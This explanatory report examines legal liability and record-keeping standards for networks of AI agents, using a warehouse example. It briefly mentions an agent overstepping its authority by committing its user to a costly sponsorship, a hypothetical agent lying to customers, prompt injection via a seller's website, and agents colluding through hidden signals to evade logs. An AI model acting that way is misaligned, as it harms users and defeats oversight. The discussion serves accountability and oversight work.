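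Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (November 2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished before the German law, but Reed Smith gives the number and adoption date of the Lithuanian act. Sweden plans to start applying its new product liability law on 1 January 2027, three weeks late, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

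These delays matter because a directive binds governments, and a victim generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. If the householder lives in Germany, she can use the new rules for agents released on or after 9 December. In a country without a new law, she may first have to argue that software is a product.

### The autonomy defence in American courts

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker, writing on the legal news site Mondaq, stresses that the statute is narrow. It does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

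If the pipes had burst in California, X, Y and Z could not defend themselves by arguing that the software acted on its own. But X could still argue that Z's agent caused the damage, and Z could blame Y's ambiguous date. Srinivasan objects that the law does not settle how several companies should divide the liability.

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defense from Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

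*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether a software supplier can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and none hired him. He sued Workday for discrimination. In 2024 the judge let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

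On this theory, an applicant might sue Z directly for an unfair ranking. But Workday's customers had chosen its software, while Z could argue that the retailer had delegated nothing to a company it did not know existed.

### Is software a product?

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that estimated how likely defendants were to commit crimes if released was not a product under New Jersey law.

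In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot he used. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its chatbot expressed. The ruling came before any trial, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. The distinction between design and ideas could help people harmed by agents when they can point to a design choice, such as a missing spending limit. It might help less when the cause is an ambiguous message between agents, which could look more like information.

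For businesses, the type of loss can matter more than the definition of a product. A panellist at the event Keith covered explained that negligence claims require a legally recognised injury. Under the economic loss rule, many American courts do not let a business sue for negligence or a product defect if it lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage. The warehouse retailer, which paid for too many cartons, would probably have to rely on its contract.

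A customer may recover little under its contract with an agent's supplier, because suppliers often cap damages, disclaim liability or require the customer to have a person supervise the agent. Customers can ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each but makes 1,000 separate purchases. The customer might try to recover more than the cap by arguing that the supplier was grossly negligent.

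Suppose the retailer pays X $50,000 a year, their contract caps damages at one year's fees, and the carton mistake costs the retailer $400,000. Unless the retailer can get around the cap, it recovers at most $50,000 from X. It has no contract with Y or Z, and the economic loss rule may prevent it from suing them. These terms do not bind outsiders, so if an agent's mistake destroys a stranger's property, the stranger can sue for the full loss, and the companies can later dispute which of them agreed to cover it.

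### Agency law and intent

Agency law determines when one party answers for what another does on its behalf. A guide on Mondaq to liability for AI agents sets out three routes:

- Under actual authority, the principal permitted the act, for example through an instruction or a software setting.
- Under apparent authority, the principal gave an outsider good reason to believe that the agent had permission.
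- Under ratification, the principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act afterwards.

A supplier that received the order for cartons could claim that Z's agent had apparent authority to buy for the retailer. The retailer might ratify the purchase if it noticed the mistake and still sold the extra goods at a profit.

These rules help decide whether a purchase binds the retailer, but they fit software imperfectly. In law, an agent must consent to act for the principal, and a program cannot consent. According to the guide, courts are therefore likely to ask whether whoever deployed the software authorised what it did.

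Many legal rules also depend on intent. Fraud, for instance, usually requires that a person know a statement is false or not care whether it is true. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, argued in 2024 that AI programs are risky agents without intentions. They want the law to judge such programs by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by having an AI agent do work that would expose the company to lawsuits if an employee did it.

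Daniel Gervais and John Nay would let courts attribute intent to an AI system's conduct for a particular legal purpose without treating the system as a person. Courts already do this with corporations. According to Jones Walker, they propose five factors:

1. how far the system went beyond what people told it to do;
2. whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
3. whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
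4. how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
5. whether it worked in a risky setting or with vulnerable people.

Suppose a sales agent repeatedly tells customers that a product is in stock when its own database shows otherwise. Gervais and Nay could treat the repetition as evidence of intent and attribute that intent to the seller. Ayres and Balkin would ask what a reasonable seller would have said. Both approaches hold a company liable for the lie, but they make little difference in the case of the misread date, because negligence and product liability do not require intent.

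### The "reasonable agent" standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks at what point an agent departs from what its user authorised. The main example is a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He could not afford the sponsorship and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

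Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. In general, a client who specifies only the result is not liable for the contractor's careless methods. The user asked for a speaking slot and did not choose how the agent would get one. Yao would therefore look first to the companies that let the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the user had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

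Under Yao's approach, the user is not liable when an agent abandons the user's goal, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the agent to do so. He draws an analogy to the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure from the job for personal reasons.

Yao's standard of reasonable care requires developers to build agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk acts, show how reliable their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that reveal tampering. A court can check for these features more easily than it can judge whether a model's reasoning was sensible. In the heating example, a confirmation message with the words "off until 12 January" would probably have prevented the damage to the pipes.

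Yao acknowledges that users may get into the habit of approving every request and that nobody has tested his framework against court decisions. The framework's analogies also concern one person and one system, so they show which safeguards a company should have installed, but not how to divide a loss among three companies that each left one out.

### Negligence or strict liability

Some scholars would hold AI developers strictly liable, as American law does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. David Vladeck, whose work Yao discusses, thinks strict liability may be the only stable solution for autonomous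 systems, because they no longer fit the usual relationship between a principal and an agent.

This would spare victims from proving what a careful developer would have done, which is hard to establish when industry practice changes every few months. It would also give developers a reason to limit the riskiest uses.

Ordinary agents, though, are not much like explosives. Many businesses already use them to write code or answer customers, so the activity is common. The danger also depends on what the developer's customers do. If a customer removes a spending limit, strict liability could make the developer pay for a loss that the customer could have prevented more cheaply. Developers might also withhold useful products, because they would pay for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits. In a network, a court would still have to decide which company was carrying on the dangerous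 activity.

Under negligence law, a court can examine what each company did. Companies that take sensible precautions are less likely to be held liable, and the standard can become stricter as practices improve. The Mondaq guide notes that conduct that looks reasonable today, such as deploying a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight, may later count as negligent. But developers can only guess how strict a court will be, and a victim without access to the records may be unable to prove carelessness.

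Negligence seems adequate for an error like the misread date, because there is an easy and obvious precaution for a court to consider. The case for strict liability is much stronger when a developer releases a system that could cause enormous damage without knowing what precautions would make it safe.

### When agents choose each other

Whatever the standard of care, courts need to connect the harm to particular companies. They could use three American doctrines to do this, but all three are harder to apply when the agents choose each other during the task.

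Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a non-defective component is usually not liable for harm caused by the finished product unless it substantially helped integrate the component into the product's design. The company that assembles the product is liable for the combination. Srinivasan points out that this assumes fixed parts that someone selected in advance, and she doubts whether company X counts as an assembler if its agent picked company Y's agent during the task. A reasonable reply is that a carmaker that let a computer order its brakes would still be responsible for the car, and X designed the process by which its agent chooses other agents.

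Employer liability depends on control, and X cannot control how Z's agent works. Agency law, however, makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, so X would be responsible to the retailer for Y and Z. But this rule assumes that X had permission to appoint them and that they agreed to act, and the messages exchanged between the three programs may not have established either.

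Courts can also hold several parties liable for one injury, but the victim must first show that each one did something wrong that contributed to it. Srinivasan considers this almost impossible to show without a record of what the agents told each other.

### A $10 million loss

Suppose the three agents control the heating in a warehouse instead of a house. The same mistake with the date bursts the pipes and destroys $10 million of another company's goods. Because this is property damage, the economic loss rule does not block the claim. A court finds X 20% at fault, Y 30% and Z 50%. X and Y can pay any amount, but Z has only $1 million.

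Srinivasan lists three ways legislators could divide such a loss. Under proportional liability, each company owes only its own share. X pays $2 million and Y pays $3 million, but Z can pay only $1 million of its $5 million, so the owner of the goods recovers $6 million and loses the other $4 million.

Under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $10 million from X or Y. Some American states then divide Z's missing $4 million between the companies that can pay, in proportion to their fault, so X would bear $3.6 million and Y $5.4 million. Without that rule, a company that has paid the owner in full can recover from each of the others only that company's own share, so X would bear $6 million if the owner had collected the full amount from it.

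Srinivasan's other option is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible. The owner claims $10 million from X without having to prove who made the mistake. X then recovers $3 million from Y and the $1 million Z has, and bears the remaining $6 million.

| Rule | Owner recovers | X bears | Y bears | Z bears | If nobody logged the handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
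| Proportional liability | $6m | $2m | $3m | $1m | The owner may recover nothing |
| Joint and several, missing share divided | $10m | $3.6m | $5.4m | $1m | The owner may recover nothing |
| Joint and several, owner collects from X, missing share not divided | $10m | $6m | $3m | $1m | The owner may recover nothing |
| Presumption against the orchestrator | $10m | $6m | $3m | $1m | X pays $10m and may bear all of it |

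Without logs, Y can insist that its agent wrote "1 December" in full, and Z can insist that it received "12 January", so the owner cannot prove which company was careless. Joint and several liability does not solve this, because it determines how much a company owes only after the owner has proved that company responsible.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that his shot was not the one that hit the man. But both hunters had been careless, whereas one of the three companies may have done nothing wrong.

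Yao suggests that when a company controlled the logging and kept poor records, the court should either assume that better records would have counted against it or make it prove it was not at fault. This gives companies a good reason to keep records, but it does not help much if the company with the missing logs is Z, which can pay only $1 million.

The presumption against the orchestrator helps the owner more and also changes X's incentives. X can recover $4 million from its partners if it has good logs but may recover nothing without them, so it has a reason to refuse partners that keep no records. It also has a reason to check whether partners can pay, since it would bear $2 million instead of $6 million if Z had $5 million of insurance. Under proportional liability, X pays $2 million whether or not Z can pay.

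The presumption can be unfair to X, which pays most of the loss despite being least at fault. Orchestrators might also deal only with large, well-insured companies, which would make it harder for small developers to compete. If X can rebut the presumption by showing that its own agent worked properly, the owner has to start again against Y and Z. Legislators who want the owner to be paid would have to make X compensate the owner before pursuing its partners.

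### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would address the part of the problem caused by Z's lack of money. If the law required Z to carry $5 million of cover, the owner would recover the full $10 million even under proportional liability, provided there were logs to establish each company's share. X would no longer have to pay for Z's mistake.

Insurance law can also make it easier for victims to collect compensation. Under Italy's new rules, a person harmed by AI can ask the company for details of its liability insurance, and the company must reply within 30 days. The victim can then sue the insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy. Germany's parliament has passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to examine both compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers and a privately financed compensation fund.

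The panel that Keith covered discussed a compulsory scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident. Its members thought AI risk was hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness.

Shared weaknesses are a particular problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, worth $10 million. But if all the companies build their agents on the same model, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims in the same week, worth $1 billion. The average annual cost might be the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second.

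A nuclear-style pool would have a similar weakness. The nuclear pool works because the operators of undamaged reactors can help pay for an accident at one plant. If one flaw affected most AI developers at once, the companies meant to share the cost would face claims of their own. A pool would also need a list of members. Regulators know who operates every reactor, but no one has a list of all the companies whose agents might join a network. A scheme limited to frontier developers would be easier to run, though it would leave out a small company like Z.

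Insurers might also encourage precautions. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents with confirmation steps and reliable logs, and surcharges for agents that can drift unchecked. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026.

Other insurers are limiting what their ordinary policies cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses drafted by Verisk, an insurance data company, to general business liability policies. These clauses exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some other types of policy, and it applies to almost any use of AI. All these clauses are optional, so two companies with similar agents may have very different protection. In the warehouse case, a certificate showing that Z had $5 million of general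 liability insurance would not reassure X or the owner of the goods unless they knew that the policy covered damage caused by AI.

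## Standards for identifying agents and recording what they do, 2023 to 2026

The owner of the ruined warehouse goods may recover nothing if X, Y and Z kept no record of what their agents told one another. To be useful in court, a record must show which company ran each agent, what the agent had permission to do, and what it received and sent. Researchers have been proposing such records for AI agents since 2024, and engineers, standards bodies and governments have adopted parts of the idea. Most of the resulting documents are voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems.

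### The first proposals

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assessed three measures. A company that runs agents could attach an identifier to their messages and requests, so that others know an agent is involved and perhaps which one. It could also monitor its agents in real time, stopping any that break a clear rule such as a spending cap, and keep activity logs for investigators to use after an incident. Such companies are well placed to do this because they can already see all of their agents' inputs and outputs, whereas the operator of a website that an agent visits sees only that site's part of the task. Chan, Ezell and colleagues call for more research into the measures and their effect on privacy before anyone adopts them widely.

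*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. An ID for the model alone would not help much, because thousands of people may be using the same model at once. Each instance's ID would contain a unique string and information such as the instance's safety certificates, its past incidents and the agent that created it. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance history. If an agent split a harmful job among ten new agents, investigators could use their IDs to trace them back to the original.

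An ID is only useful if others can trust it. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, which ordinary web encryption prevents, or forge a new one, which a digital signature from the issuer exposes. An attacker might also copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. To prevent this, the issuer must also tie the ID cryptographically to the particular agent's output. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors recommended limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use online services.

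*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that an agent's ID might contain. Identity binding links the agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for it. Certification makes claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. Certificates can be worthless if nobody supervises the certifier. The paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing. One study found that sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

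### Who is behind the agent?

By 2026, these proposals could be combined with existing security techniques to make a handoff auditable. In the warehouse example, suppose Y's agent asks Z's agent to buy 40 cartons of printer paper, and Z's agent buys 40 pallets, or 2,000 cartons.

Each agent first needs an identifier tied to a responsible company. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop held that August by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Y would register its agent with an independent registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little to Z on its own, but the registry could use it to find Y.

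The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, the tests it has passed, what it is allowed to do and who gave it permission. Z could ignore the profile for a trivial request but check it before making a large payment. Hadfield and colleagues believe companies could start using this system without a new law or government body.

Many companies would first have to stop running several agents under one login. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share a key and one makes a bad purchase, the key does not show which one made it.

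The main objection to identifiers is that they would make surveillance easier. As agents take over people's shopping, banking and letters, records of what an agent did reveal more about its user's life. Chan, Ezell and their co-authors warn that governments, or the companies that run the agents, could abuse this information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that a leaked log could help criminals choose targets.

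The workshop design addresses part of this problem. A pairwise identifier differs for each company the agent deals with, so two shops cannot match their records to profile one customer. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data and disclose it only through due legal process. This is much better than putting the user's name in every message, but the registry would still attract hackers, and the protection would depend on how easily officials could obtain a disclosure order.

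### Agents that carry no identifier

Some agents will have no identifier, either because nobody required one or because their owners want to hide. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace them without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the unknown agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for that text to find the customer's account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost every time when the owner was not trying to avoid detection. For owners who filter or rewrite what their agents read, the paper proposes canaries whose meaning survives paraphrasing and whose removal makes the agent worse at its task.

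This method works only if a supplier has searchable records, and someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer has no such supplier. Chan, Ezell and their co-authors suggest that cloud companies could detect large deployments of this kind from the computing power they use, but small ones would be much harder to find.

Restricting what an unidentified agent can do may be more practical for small deployments. Hadfield and colleagues would demand more information before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or orders biological materials. Payment companies already check their customers' identities, so they could refuse to move money for an unregistered agent, though the agent could still read websites. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict rules could push unregistered agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no comparable identity checks.

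### Permission that shrinks at each handoff

A company dealing with a retailer's AI agent also needs to know what the retailer has allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets someone give an app access to their calendar without handing over a password. The app receives a token, a digital pass for certain actions. An agent's token can name the user and the agent separately, so the company can tell that the agent is acting for the retailer and is not the retailer itself.

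*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, has rules for longer chains of delegation. The recipient must check every delegation in the chain, and no agent may pass on more authority than it has. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets companies cap the number of handoffs.

Suppose the paper costs $30 a carton. The retailer lets X's agent spend up to $2,000 before Friday evening. X's agent gives Y's agent a limit of $1,500, and Y's agent gives Z's agent a limit of $1,300. The correct order costs $1,200. When Z's agent tries to pay $60,000 for 40 pallets, Z's software compares the price with the limit and blocks the payment.

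The permission should also specify whether an agent may delegate to others. X can more easily argue that it had authority to appoint Y if the retailer's permission allows delegation, and has a much weaker case if the permission forbids it.

Spending limits are easy to compare because they are numbers, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that companies have no shared vocabulary for most other permissions. One company might let an agent "manage supplies" while another lets it "buy consumables", and software cannot reliably tell which is broader. As of April 2026, they found no production-ready standard for tracing a permission through several handoffs. They argue that having a person approve each step on a phone would be too slow for agents that act in seconds.

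### Signed records, trace numbers and cancellation

When Y's agent sends the order, Y's software signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Z's software signs a receipt and, after the purchase, a statement of what its agent did. Both companies keep copies. If either later changes a word, the signature no longer matches, so Z cannot claim that it received an order for "40 pallets" when Y sent one for "40 cartons".

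X's software also gives the task a trace number, which every later agent records and passes on. Programmers already use such numbers to follow a request through ordinary web software. An investigator can search each company's log for the trace number, without the central database that the Consolidated Audit Trail needs to connect brokers' separate identifiers. Each task should get a new number, since a permanent one would undo the privacy benefit of pairwise identifiers.

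Finally, the retailer needs a way to revoke its permission. X would mark the permission as cancelled, and the other companies' software would have to check the permission's status before each important action. Permissions that expire quickly limit the damage if a cancellation message is lost. In one existing design, a secure vault holds the passwords and the agent gets only a reference to them, which the agent's owner can disable immediately.

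Revocation cannot reverse a completed payment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses separate rollback systems for undoing an agent's actions, but these would need the seller or the bank to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

A record of the handoff from Y to Z might look like this if Z had failed to enforce the limit:

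| Field | Sample entry | Dispute it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | 8c41-77f0 | Whether the purchase belongs to the retailer's request |
| Previous handoff | X to Y, record 5531 | Who brought Y into the task |
| Sender | Agent Y-17, registered to company Y | Whose agent gave the instruction |
| Recipient | Agent Z-04, version 3.2, registered to company Z | Whose agent acted, and whether Z had updated it since an audit |
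| Permission | For the retailer: buy paper, at most $1,300, no further delegation | Whether Z's agent exceeded its authority |
| Expiry | 6 March 2026, 18:00 UTC | Whether the permission had run out |
| Instruction | "Order 40 cartons" | Whether Y's agent gave the unit |
| Output | "Ordered 40 pallets, paid $60,000" | What Z's agent did |
| Times | Received 14:02:07, paid 14:02:09 | Which event came first |
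| Revocation | No cancellation at 14:02:09 | Whether Z's agent paid after the retailer had cancelled |
| Signatures | Y on the instruction, Z on the receipt and output | Whether either company changed its account later |

The record would be strong evidence against Z. If the instruction had been only "Order 40", Y would share much more of the blame.

It does not explain why Z's agent changed the unit. The model might have made a mistake, Z's software might have used pallets by default, or someone might have hidden an instruction on the seller's website. Otsuka and colleagues stress that current identity systems can authenticate an agent's credentials but cannot verify that its reasoning is genuine and unmanipulated. Z could save the text its model wrote while planning the purchase, but that text is not always a reliable guide to what caused the action. Rerunning the agent may not help, because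 the same model can respond differently to the same input.

This gap matters more for some legal claims than for others. The retailer can show that Z's agent exceeded a spending limit without knowing why. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause, and so might a court deciding whether Z could have foreseen the mistake.

### The cost of keeping records

Storage is cheap if the records are short. At 2 kilobytes each, records of a million handoffs a day would take up about 366 gigabytes over six months. Storing that much would cost about $7 a month at two cents per gigabyte, a typical monthly price for cloud storage. Full documents and conversations take up far more space. Companies would also have to protect their signing keys, secure the logs and answer requests from investigators, and these costs would be a greater burden for a small firm than for a large one.

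Volunteers on open-source projects can write software that records handoffs, but they do not control the computers of people who download it, and any user can delete the logging code. A duty to keep logs therefore makes more sense for the company that runs an agent than for whoever published the code. A law could also exempt small deployments until their agents make payments or handle sensitive data. The records would then be incomplete, but a hobbyist whose agent sorts photographs would not have to keep logs.

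### Which standards exist?

None of the main documents on agents covers every field in the sample record. Some specify how a product works, some describe how a company should organise itself, and others only give advice.

| Document | What it specifies | Does it bind anyone? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for managing AI within an organisation | Only through certification or contracts | Published December 2023 |
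| Model Context Protocol | A product's connections to tools and data | Only products that claim to support it | Revised 28 July 2026 |
| Agent2Agent | A product's communication with other agents | Only products that claim to support it | Version 1.0, April 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | The format of a product's activity records | No | Still in development in 2025 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Advice for organisations that deploy agents | No | Launched January 2026 |
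| Berkeley's agentic AI risk profile | Advice on managing risks from agents | No | Published early 2026 |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing yet; a programme to develop standards | No | Launched February 2026 |
| NIST's agent identity project | Nothing yet; a concept paper | No | Comments closed April 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its performance. An outside body can certify that the organisation does this. A certificate for Z would suggest that someone at Z manages AI risks, but not that its agent can distinguish cartons from pallets.

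The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to use tools and data sources. Otsuka and colleagues list several weaknesses in the protocol. Once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there without a separate check for each. Records are scattered among the tools' own logs, and a tool call includes no verifiable reference to the user's consent. Their survey appeared three months before MCP's latest revision, so some of this may have changed.

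Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and later gave to the Linux Foundation, is closer to what the warehouse network needs. Each agent publishes a card with its name, skills and login requirements, which other agents can read before sending it a task. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. A company can sign its agent's card to prove that nobody has altered it. However, the company writes the card itself, and no outsider has to confirm that the agent has the skills listed. A2A also leaves decisions about permissions to other protocols.

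OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its conventions for AI give common names to events such as calling an agent or using a tool, and its trace numbers can connect events across programs. By default, the conventions leave out message content, which often includes private information. In the warehouse case, this default would protect the retailer's privacy but leave the word "cartons" out of the record. Companies could encrypt the instruction, store it separately and decrypt it only in a dispute.

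Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that protocols like MCP and A2A can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted that authority. They propose a legal registry built on their own architecture, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The distinction is still useful, because a valid token proves that one company's software gave another company's agent access, but a court must still decide whether the first company was authorised to grant it.

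### Government guidance and NIST's work

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its framework for agents at Davos in January 2026. It covers accountability and human oversight, among other subjects, but has no penalties. The country's Cyber Security Agency had published more specific guidance in October 2025, telling organisations to keep a register of trusted agents, give them short-lived credentials, and stop one agent from passing its privileges to another without explicit authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues note that a companion paper to this guidance still describes agent identity and delegation as an unsolved problem.

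The Berkeley profile, from the University of California's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, adapts the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to agents. Companies can use it to decide which risks to examine and who should manage them, but it does not give them a common format for their records.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. It covers how to authenticate agents, limit their access, prove afterwards what they did, and defend them against malicious instructions.

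The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for a conference talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's documents do not bind companies, but Pillsbury says they often influence what regulators expect and what government buyers demand. A court might also consult them when deciding what reasonable care required.

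### What 30 deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines what developers tell the public about their agents. It covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. All 30 were publicly available, could do many kinds of tasks with limited supervision, and were either popular or made by a major company.

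Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, and another researcher checked every entry. They used only material that was public at the end of 2025 and did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

| What the developer disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report security flaws | 18 |
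| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Stable technical details that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent, not just its underlying model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Of the index's 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in only one. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so the index measures disclosure rather than safety. But customers cannot rely on unpublished tests when choosing an agent, and an auditor would have to start by asking the developer for the results.

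The lack of safety reports on the agents themselves matters because adding a payment tool or long-term memory to a model can create risks that a test of the model alone would miss. Most of the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Evaluators can therefore concentrate on a few models, but a flaw in one could affect many agents at once.

Few of these agents could take part in the auditable handoff described above. Twenty support MCP, but only six support A2A, all of them business platforms. Twenty-one do not disclose by default that they are AI, as far as public documents show, and six make their web traffic look like it comes from an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that cryptographically signed its requests to websites. This shows that a mass-market product can sign requests, though the signature identifies only the sending agent and does not record a chain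 of permissions.

### Who could require these records

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, ask who can act when one organisation runs every agent, when several share a platform with agreed rules, and when agents meet on the open internet.

A company that runs every agent could make them log each handoff immediately. A marketplace shared by several companies could admit only those that agree to keep signed records, and expel any that don't. This would work for the warehouse agents if X, Y and Z all traded through the same marketplace. Members would still have different interests, so the marketplace would need someone to check the records.

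On the open internet, Z can refuse an agent without a valid identifier, but it cannot make X or Y keep logs. Reid and colleagues consider two approaches here. An organisation can restrict what its agent does, or it can let a general-purpose agent operate under overlapping sources of governance, such as public registries and industry bodies. For the warehouse, limiting X's agent to partners whose records X can inspect seems sensible until more companies support common identifiers.

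The report identifies gaps in agent identity standards and in methods for testing groups of agents, but it does not recommend particular laws. It also warns that agents could coordinate through hidden signals or communicate in ways people cannot read, so a complete log of their messages might look harmless.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI goes further by proposing five areas of work: identifying agents, evaluating them, monitoring them, reporting incidents and giving companies incentives to behave responsibly. The memo grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. For evaluation, it proposes test environments where agents from different developers interact, so researchers can look for conflict, collusion and attempts to manipulate other agents. Such tests could reveal, before anyone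 loses money, that Z's agent misreads units, and the handoff records would show testers where the mistake occurred.

The memo's incentives include liability, insurance and procurement standards. Procurement could work soonest, because a government department can require signed handoff records in its next contract without waiting for a new law. This would reach only companies seeking government contracts. An insurer could ask for the same records before covering a payment agent, which would reach some companies that never sell to governments.

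## American state laws and the outside audit of AI developers, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, the first American state law to make the largest AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires an outside auditor to check every year whether each company kept to its plan.

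California's legislature had already tried to require audits in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then commissioned a report from academic experts. In June 2025 they proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose more and report harmful incidents, and outside researchers would get legal protection for testing models, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

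California's SB 53 lets AI companies design their own safety measures but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state gives companies this freedom because they know most about their own models, and that the evidence should also help legislators decide what to require next. The law does not require companies to pay for outside checks.

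### Three laws on safety frameworks

All three laws mainly require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting severe risks from their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses much of the California law's wording. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

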